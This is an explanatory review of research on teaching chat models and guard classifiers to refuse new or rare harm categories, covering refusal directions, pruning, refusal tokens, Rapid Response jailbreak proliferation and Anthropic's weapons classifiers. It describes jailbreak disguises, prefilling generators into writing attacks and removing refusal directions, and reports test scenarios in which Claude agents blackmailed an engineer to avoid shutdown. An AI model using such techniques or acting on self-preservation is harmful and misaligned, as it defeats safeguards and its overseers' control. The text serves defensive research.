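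None of these studies directly tested whether a chat model learns anything specific to a new harm category from a few refusals. Such a test would start with a category that the model does not yet refuse. The developer would train one copy of the model on five refusals from that category and another on five refusals from other categories, then give both copies new requests from the category and harmless requests close to it. If both copies improved equally, the first would have learned nothing specific to the category from its five examples. The test should also include the old categories, because uneven training data can cause interference between categories.

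### When training helps only on similar cases

Good results on a new category can mislead if the test requests closely resemble the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, Claude models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had used ordinary chats, and it had not carried over to situations where they used tools. This differs from refusing a user's harmful request because the model itself chose the harmful action. But Anthropic faced the similar problem of extending good behaviour to a kind of case that the training data had missed.

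Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like its tests for misbehaviour, all showing the assistant behaving well. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. Yet training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so the test results alone would have overstated the improvement.

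A very different dataset worked better. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better in the audits. Answer quality was crucial. When Anthropic left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

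For a rare harm category, this is a reason to write refusals that explain what makes the request harmful, and to test the model on requests unlike the training examples. The evidence is only indirect, because the experiments were on agents and used three million tokens, which is far more data than five refusals.

Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from a few examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a written specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A developer with only five refusals might therefore get better results from them by first training the model on documents that explain the new category.

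## What refusal shares across harm categories

Zhang and colleagues restored refusals of many kinds of harmful request by training on a single refusal, which suggests that a chat model declines different harms partly through a shared mechanism. If so, a developer adding a rare category might only have to connect it to that existing mechanism. Several teams have looked for one inside chat models.

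As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, known as an activation. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the list has 3,584 numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across these numbers. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the activations for prompts the model refuses, then subtract the average for prompts it answers. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

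x′ = x + αr

Here x is the activation, r is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of x that lies along r. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction made chat models answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They treated harmful requests as a single class, so their work left unclear whether fraud, malware and hate speech each have their own direction.

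### Pruning with one category and testing on another

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, changed models' weights instead of their activations. They looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, set them to zero (pruning) and measured what the model could still write. Each weight w gets a score:

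score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on a harmful answer. It is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about −score(w). If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1. Such a weight helps produce the harmful answer and is a candidate for pruning. Orgad and colleagues did not prune candidates that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

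To test whether categories share these weights, the team scored the weights on examples of one category and measured harm on another. Because some requests belong to two categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, a language model labelled each example with every category that applied. The team then dropped examples that also belonged to the test category and checked the rest by hand. The test requests came from HEx-PHI and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. The team also used jailbreaks, because refusals would otherwise have hidden what the model could still write.

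The effect carried over strongly between almost all pairs of categories. For example, removing the weights found with malware examples substantially reduced the models' ability to write hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The team pruned only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. When the team chose weights using all the categories together, harm scores fell by 82% to 95% in the three main models, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five percentage points.

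This is evidence of a shared mechanism for writing harmful content, but not for refusing to, because the weights for the two barely overlapped. But refusals seem to share a mechanism too. Removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers made the models as compliant as removing them from every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, five of the 32 layers were enough. The model's harm score then averaged 0.72 out of 1 over 150 requests from the five categories, which suggests that refusals in most of these categories depend on the same few layers.

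Developers commonly train models to refuse all five categories, and Orgad and colleagues did not test a model whose training had left one out. A category missing from the training data might share far fewer weights with the others, because the shared weights seem to depend on training. Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of its training, with its refusals removed, and allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to ten points. Pruning cut harm by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the preference training that followed. The cross-category tests also needed at least 50 examples, because pruning with fewer often damaged the model's general abilities.

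Pruning also affected responses to acceptable requests. Llama 3.1 refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice after pruning, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all such questions but often apologised first.

### What is specific to each category

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the harm signal that categories share from the part that belongs to one category. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording. One prompt asks how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund, for example, and its partner asks how to file one's own tax refund correctly. Subtracting the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones gives the category's harm vector, v_c. The same calculation on pairs from all the categories gives a general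 harm vector, v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after removing the part that lies along v_g:

residual = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ, where ĝ = v_g ÷ ‖v_g‖

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If harmful requests about payments average (7, 15) and harmless ones average (5, 4), then v_c is (2, 11). Let v_g be (3, 4), which has length 5, so ĝ is (0.6, 0.8). The calculation is then:

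v_c · ĝ = 2 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.8 = 10

shared part = 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)

residual = (2, 11) − (6, 8) = (−4, 3)

The residual is at right angles to general harm, since −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0. Park and colleagues steered along the residual by a fraction of the length of v_g. A fraction of 0.25 adds (−1, 0.75), which moves a harmless request from (5, 4) to (4, 4.75) and leaves its component along general harm at 6.2. If the model now treats the request differently, the category-specific part caused the change.

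They applied this to about 100 harmless requests in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and in another they checked whether the model refused. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence raised harm judgements the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The other five, including those for malware and fraud, had little effect, so they may mostly represent the subject rather than its harmfulness.

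Refusals did not always follow these judgements. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. The difference between those refusal rates is uncertain because they represent only about one and seven requests. The gap between about 60 additional harm judgements and one refusal is much harder to explain by chance.

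Most residuals also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they were at right angles to it where Park and colleagues added them. A category-specific signal can therefore feed into the shared one. A new category might trigger existing refusals this way, but the experiment did not test this. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. They would have excluded requests for help with a new payment scam if the model complied with them.

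### Eleven directions with similar effects

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. Six types concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The last covers mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. They computed each direction from 32 prompts of the relevant type and 32 harmless ones.

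The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and several scored close to 0. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete requests.

Steering along these directions still had similar effects. The test set had 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group right. The table shows four of the directions in Llama 3 8B.

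| Direction added | Refused, should refuse | Refused, should answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| General safety | 99% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 92% | 90% | 51.0% |
| Incomplete request | 65% | 70% | 47.5% |

Across all 11 directions and three models, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Steering made the models refuse more often but did not make them better at choosing what to refuse. The directions gave similar results partly because the models refused nearly everything at the steering strengths used. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, although most of the directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

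The types differed more when directions were removed. On a mixed test set, removing the hate-speech direction eliminated 0.4% to 19.1% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from all 11 types eliminated 69.5% to 87.1%. The types therefore seem to share a component that a direction computed from one type captures poorly. The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but removing it eliminated only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on the mixed set, and the two results are hard to reconcile.

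The directions differed most clearly in how the steered models refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Using sparse autoencoders, which Li and colleagues used to choose training examples, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all the refusal types and many others that appeared in only one or a few. The common features could push the model towards refusing while the others shape its explanation, which would explain why the styles differed even though refusal rates were similar.

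Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the wording more directly in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model questions about its own instructions, which it already declined to answer, while adding a direction computed from harmful requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16.

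They also found signs that whether the model refuses depends on partly different features in each category. Switching off 250 features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model's instructions at 100%. Switching off 250 features linked to questions about instructions cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. These tests had only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and many of the lost refusals became evasive answers. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts.

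### Refusal Tokens: a separate control for each type

Developers can also build a category structure into a model. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put one of six special tokens at the start of every training answer. One token marked an ordinary answer, and the other five marked different types of refusal. After training, the model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else, so the token's probability works like a classifier's score.

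The developer can set a threshold T for each refusal type. If a type's token is the most probable of the five refusal tokens and its probability exceeds T, the system inserts that token, and the model usually then refuses. Lowering T produces more refusals of that type without retraining.

Only one of the five types covers unsafe requests. The others are mostly kinds of unanswerable request, much like the four Joad and colleagues used. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary chats, about 10,000 refusals, and about 1,000 acceptable requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. They then set a threshold of 0.1 for the two types with the lowest refusal rates across their models. The last column shows a model with one token for all refusals and the same threshold.

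| Share refused | Five tokens, no threshold | Threshold for the first two types | Single token, threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treats the model as a person | 85.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| No definite answer | 85.6% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| Incomplete | 88.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 85.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Unsafe | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Acceptable but similar | 11.6% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

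The separate thresholds raised refusals of the two chosen types by about five and eight points, with almost no increase in over-refusal. The single threshold raised refusals of acceptable requests from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for the test, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

They also switched off one token at a time. This lowered refusals of the matching type and had little effect on the others, but requests that treat the model as a person were an exception. Many of these also fit another type. For example, the model could refuse a request for share tips because it has no current market data.

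The refusal tokens give weaker control over safety refusals. The model with five refusal tokens refused 88.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. It still refused 72.5% with all five switched off, so most of these refusals did not depend on the tokens.

Training a model to refuse one type of question can also make it refuse others. Jain and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 refusals of questions about events after its training data ended. The model then refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none, and about 50% of other unanswerable requests, up from about 40%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to the training prevented both increases. Training on acceptable requests that resemble a rare harm category may therefore also limit changes in how the model responds to other requests. Training separate expert models is another way to limit such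 changes.

In principle, a developer could give a rare category its own token and adjust its threshold later. But these experiments used thousands of refusals, and none tested a new token with only a few. The training may also create part of the category structure. Khindkar and Povarova mention a 2026 follow-up in which Alagharu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with category tokens and then found separable directions for the different refusal types.

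### Recognising the new category

A shared way of refusing helps with a new category only if the model can tell the harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Otherwise, as in the earlier payment-scam example, any push toward refusal that is strong enough to stop the harmful requests also blocks the harmless ones. The 50% accuracy in Joad and colleagues' tests shows the same problem across whole test sets.

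A model can also recognise harm without refusing. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusal weights from Llama 3.1 8B, it refused only 6% of harmful requests. When asked directly whether such requests were harmful, it still answered yes 99% of the time, although it also answered yes for 39% of harmless ones, up from 2%.

A developer with five harmful nuclear requests could start by asking the model whether each of them could cause harm, then asking the same about harmless requests from a student or a radiographer. If the model classifies them correctly but still answers the harmful ones, training on a few refusals might be enough to connect the category to the model's existing refusal mechanism. If it can't tell them apart, five refusals probably won't be enough. The check is imperfect because a model may classify a request correctly when asked about it but not use that classification when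 answering.

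## Rapid Response: turning one observed attack into many training examples

If a developer has too few examples to train on, a language model can generate similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. From one successful jailbreak of a given style, they generated about a thousand variants and trained a guard classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in that style then fell by a factor of more than 240.

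In these experiments, examples of attack styles (ways of disguising a request) were scarce, but the disguised requests were of familiar kinds. The result therefore does not carry over directly to rare harm categories. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, later used a similar method for new categories and it worked well, but they started from at least 30 examples and a written description.

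### Why one attack can yield a thousand examples

A jailbreak prompt has the form a(p), where p is a harmful request and a is the disguise. A developer who has seen one new attack has a single example of a, but already has a long list of harmful requests. Applying the new disguise to each request gives many examples of the attack on different subjects.

Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the observed attack and a different harmful request. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied it to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts for each attack style.

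Guards often miss familiar harms when requests are disguised in a new way. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When three attacks disguised the same requests, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

With a new harm category, the developer is instead short of p. Many disguises are already known, but disguising or rewording one request a thousand times does little to show where the category ends. A language model given a request about enriching uranium might write a thousand more about uranium and none about a hospital's radiation source.

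### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which used the observed attacks, the variants and some harmless prompts:

- Guard fine-tuning trains the guard further on all of these.
- Guard few-shot leaves the guard unchanged and puts the five most similar attacks or variants in its prompt each time it checks a request.
- The embedding defence trains a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts.
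- The regex defence has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, then blocks any request that fits one of them.
- The defence prompt adds a reminder to the user's request, which a language model has written to counter a similar known attack.

Only the defence prompt tries to make the chat model itself refuse. The other four block requests before they reach it.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. The team used LoRA to train Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 attacks and variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

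A guard can catch more attacks simply by blocking more of everything, so after training, the team adjusted the guard's threshold until the system refused the same share of prompts as before. For example, if the guard flagged 2% of harmless prompts before training and 5% afterwards, they would raise the threshold until it flagged 2% again. Any remaining improvement must come from separating attacks from harmless prompts more accurately.

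### How far attack success fell

The benchmark has six attack styles, such as encoding a request or leading up to it over several turns. Peng and colleagues ran them against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with the guard screening requests to each model. They used one set of 100 harmful requests for training and another for testing the same styles. A third set tested modified styles, such as a different encoding, to imitate attackers who adapt to a new defence. A judge model decided whether each attack had produced a harmful answer.

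Given one example of each style, guard fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the same styles and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the modified ones. The 240-fold figure is imprecise because that test had at most 1,800 attacks (100 requests, six styles and three models). At most seven can have succeeded after the update, so a few more or fewer successes would change the figure a lot.

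The regex defence also achieved a reduction of more than 15-fold on the same styles after one example. It did much worse on the modified styles, presumably because a pattern written for one wording often fails to match another. Most of the defences improved with more observed attacks.

All five defences refused more harmless WildChat prompts than the original system did, and guard fine-tuning increased refusals the least. But this was an easy test of over-refusal. The guard had trained on other WildChat prompts, and the collection's creators had filtered out inappropriate content, which probably also removed many harmless requests that sound harmful. Peng and colleagues did not rewrite harmless requests in the style of the attacks, so the guard may have learned to treat the style itself as harmful. If so, it could refuse harmless role play, which many people enjoy.

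### What the variants contributed

To measure how much the variants helped, Peng and colleagues tested between 0 and 1,000 attempts per style, again starting from one observed attack of each style. With guard fine-tuning, the attack success rate, averaged over the same and modified styles, fell from about 12% without variants to 1.3% with 1,000 attempts. The version without variants repeated the observed attack until the dataset was equally large, so the ninefold improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than extra training.

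The other defences gained less. Variants roughly halved attack success for the regex and embedding defences. Without variants, the defence prompt did better than guard fine-tuning or regex, but variants barely improved it, and with them it did worse than guard fine-tuning. A developer who cannot generate variants might therefore get more from a defence prompt than from training on one repeated example.

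The quality of the generating model mattered less than the number of variants. The team compared generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. For guard fine-tuning, attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, although it did not fall steadily as the generators improved. The other four defences hardly benefited from a stronger generator. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results may also depend on how varied a generator's output is and how often it refuses to write attacks.

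Some variants were faulty. In one published example, the harmful request had become a harmless one about an emergency warning signal. The team seems to have trained on every variant, since six styles with 1,000 attempts each would give the 6,000 in the training set. The guard would therefore have learned to block some requests that were harmless apart from their disguise.

### Later tests on new attacks

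The gains largely held when Anthropic tried the method on attacks written by people. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier set of guards. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a guard on variants of the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell about 20-fold, from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into production could take days.

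Anthropic had thousands of earlier prompts to draw on, so this did not test learning from one example. The same people may also have used similar attacks in both halves. Over-refusal was a clearer problem than in the WildChat test. On a set of difficult biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the guard blocked more general biology. Anthropic expects that generating harmless questions about advanced biology would reduce these errors.

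A similar side effect appeared in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new guard blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement is evidence that a developer can quickly block one reported technique, but it doesn't mention generated variants, so we can't tell from it whether proliferation was responsible.

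In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapted chat models' own refusals without changing the models' parameters. They stored 100 examples of each new attack, paired with safe answers, and added the examples most similar to each incoming request to the model's prompt. Average attack success fell from 53.4% to 20.4% on one attack style from Peng and colleagues' benchmark, and from 58.3% to 9.7% on another. Guard fine-tuning achieved larger falls, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. The chat models' scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little on average, but these benchmarks do not measure over-refusal.

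Chen, Wei and colleagues object that repeatedly fine-tuning language models is expensive and may make them forget earlier training, though the cost matters less for a small, separate guard model.

All these responses depend on someone noticing the first attack. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of prompts and found that the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels prevented most of this increase, but did not work for completely new kinds of attack. To find those, they separated the disguise in a prompt from the request, attached the disguise to questions already known to be harmful, and checked whether a chat model answered. This found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed. It would not find a new harm category, because people can ask for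 a new kind of harm in plain words, with no disguise to test.

### New harm categories at Sangfor

Ming and colleagues built their system for a guard sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. The system handles both new attack styles and new harm categories, but generates examples differently for each. For a new style, it works much like Rapid Response, rewriting known requests, both harmful and harmless, in that style. For a new category, language models imitate at least 30 examples while varying the topic, guided by a description of the category. The harmless examples are all about the category's subject. For gambling, they include requests for content that discourages it.

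Each round produces about 4,000 examples. A language model checks the labels against criteria written for that style or category, which should catch faulty variants like the one about a warning signal. Sangfor then retrains the 1.7-billion-parameter guard. The table gives F1 out of 100 for six threats, before and after the round that dealt with each. The last column shows AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues designed to update itself when it detects prompts unlike its training data.

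| New threat | Type | Before | After | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | Attack style | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Role play | Attack style | 87.3 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | Attack style | 68.7 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Harm category | 24.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harm category | 70.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
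| Help with gambling | Harm category | 60.0 | 98.6 | 86.4 |

Generated examples thus worked at least as well for the categories as for the attack styles. The test prompts came mostly from real traffic and excluded the examples that started each round. But Sangfor released a new version only if its F1 on the new threat was at least 95, so the scores in the "After" column partly reflect that selection.

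AdaptiveGuard did well on attack styles, which Yang and colleagues built it to handle, but a method that adapts well to new attacks can still miss a new kind of harm entirely. In their own tests, AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack. At Sangfor, it never updated on the two misinformation categories because it did not detect their ordinary wording as unusual.

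The harmless examples proved as important as the harmful ones. Before training, Sangfor's guard already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. More harmful variants alone could not have fixed these false positives. After training on both kinds of example, the guard caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On gambling, recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

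Training on more variants did not always give better results. Ming and colleagues ran each generated example through the current guard eight times. They kept all the difficult examples, which the guard misclassified or was uncertain about, plus some of the easier ones. On gambling, training on the 2,740 selected examples gave an F1 of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for all 4,000 and 90.1 for the 2,080 difficult examples alone.

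### What the first examples leave out

None of this shows that one example is enough for a new harm category. Ming and colleagues did not test fewer than 30 examples, or separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the description. The generators' pretraining data presumably also included a lot about gambling, so they could add card games and casinos that the examples left out. They would have less to add for a new payment scam, and a single example would not show which similar payments are legitimate.

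Generated examples can also be too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested generated images in specialised fields with very little data. Correct, realistic images tended to be easier to classify than real ones, so they did little to improve the classifier's decision boundary. Sangfor's gambling examples were more useful, since about half of them were difficult for its guard to classify. However, text about gambling is probably much easier to generate well than specialised images.

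The generating model may also refuse to write the examples. Peng and colleagues got around this by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, so that it continued as if it had already agreed. Ming and colleagues used three different models, partly because a single one refused too often. Refusals could be a bigger obstacle for nuclear weapons, where the subject itself is sensitive. Models can also lack the necessary skill. Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats over two months, and the exception was an attack in a language the generators handled poorly. Sangfor's staff took over after two failed rounds.

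Even with a perfect generator, rapid response can't start until an attack has been observed. Peng and colleagues caution that it may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do serious damage. For such categories, a developer needs a defence before the first attack succeeds, which is why Anthropic's weapons classifiers start from a written description of the harm.

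## Anthropic's weapons classifiers: synthetic data from an expert's description

Anthropic has built several weapons classifiers from written descriptions of the harm. It developed one, for nuclear weapons, through a partnership with the US government in 2025. The others are constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains on synthetic data generated from a list of harmful and harmless topics.

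### An agency and a company that could not share data

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the US agency that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. After a year of testing, the two organisations started work on a classifier. They could not share what they needed to build an ordinary labelled dataset, because some of what NNSA knew about the content of worrying conversations was classified, and Anthropic had to protect the user data in its real conversations.

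According to Anthropic, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wrote a list of risk indicators that separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier. Anthropic also took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback and repeated the cycle.

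The published accounts are less clear about how the list became a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, whereas Anthropic's account mentions them only for testing. A general language model could also apply the indicators without being trained on them, if they were included in its prompt each time it checked a conversation.

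### How much 300 test prompts can show

The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign prompts. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but the test was too small to support that claim.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. The published percentages then give a good idea of how many were benign. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the harmful share of the test:

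0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

Only about 27% of the prompts were benign. The smallest test size above 300 prompts that fits all the percentages is about 316. At that size, the classifier would have missed 12 of about 231 harmful prompts and correctly passed about 85 benign ones.

Zero false positives in 85 tests is compatible with a false positive rate well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

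(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 150 benign prompts, the number an even split of 300 would give, the bound is 2%. For 85, it is about 3.5%, or one harmless nuclear conversation in 29. With 219 caught out of 231, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

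These ranges account only for chance, and they assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples and that real traffic was more complex. It also refined the classifier over several rounds of testing, and it doesn't say whether the final figures come from prompts not used in those rounds. If they don't, the figures are probably too high.

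There is also no comparison with a classifier built without NNSA's list. A capable language model might also score well on clear examples if simply asked whether a user seems to be developing a nuclear weapon, so we can't tell how much of the classifier's performance comes from the specialists' list and how much from the underlying model's training data about nuclear weapons.

### Turning a written list into training data

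Anthropic has published much more about its constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) uses "constitution" to mean a list of harmful and harmless topics, which is separate from Claude's constitution. The harmful list for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly, and evading the controls on them. The harmless list includes the chemistry of cooking, medicines, fireworks and water purification.

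The team turned these lists into training data using a "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse. The model wrote requests on each topic, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. This reduces the problem Ming and colleagues had with generators refusing, though another model still had to filter out a few refusals. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks.

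Anthropic trained two guard classifiers on the synthetic data and a pool of ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's input. The other scores the chat model's answer token by token as it appears and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten of the team's test questions. But this version was far too cautious, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

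For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the team greatly expanded the harmless list, generated more data and adjusted the thresholds. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

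This version also stopped more jailbreaks and caused fewer extra refusals than a larger model with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. Generating a lot of data from a description therefore worked better here than showing a larger model a few examples. However, the 32 examples came from the same synthetic dataset, so the result doesn't show how synthetic data compares with real data.

The classifiers worked best when the team started from a plain pretrained model, and worse when it started from a version that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this earlier training had taught the model a broader definition of harm, which treated any discussion of explosives as dangerous, for example, while the constitution covered only chemical weapons. If they are right, the classifiers had to learn a new, narrower category rather than only revive the model's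 existing refusals, and those refusals made it harder to learn.

In the jailbreak tests, though, all the attacks on the later version tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks varied much more in how they disguised the questions than in subject, so the tests could also have missed a dangerous topic that the harmful list left out.

### Defining a category by its neighbours

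The harmless list contains three groups of topics:

- Harmless chemistry, such as how soap works.
- Harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing or making a fake ID.
- Harmless requests unrelated to chemistry, such as a workout plan.

Phishing is labelled harmless here because this guard is only meant to detect weapons content. The chat model or another guard can deal with phishing.

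To measure what the harmless list contributed, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the synthetic harmless data, leaving the pool of ordinary text as the only source of harmless examples. Including the list improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%.

Harmless training examples can improve detection because they let the developer lower the threshold. Suppose a disguised weapons request scores 0.7 and a question about water treatment scores 0.8. The developer has to set the threshold above 0.8 to avoid flagging the question, so the guard misses the weapons request. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the question's score to 0.3, the developer can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the request, which still scores 0.7.

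The team then removed one group at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks answers, and no single group mattered most for both. Examples close to the boundary were therefore not enough. A classifier trained only on chemical weapons and harmless chemistry might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal or contains particular words. Some of the topics unrelated to chemical weapons, such as purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production, share vocabulary with the harmful list and seem designed to prevent the classifier from reacting to words alone. Removing a group presumably also left less training data, so the group's content may not explain the whole loss.

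A specialist's description of a rare category would leave out much of what the guard needs if it covered only the harm. NNSA's indicators were meant to separate weapons development from energy, medicine and policy, so they at least addressed the legitimate topics closest to it.

Even a long harmless list leaves gaps, and false positives rose sharply on some kinds of chemistry.

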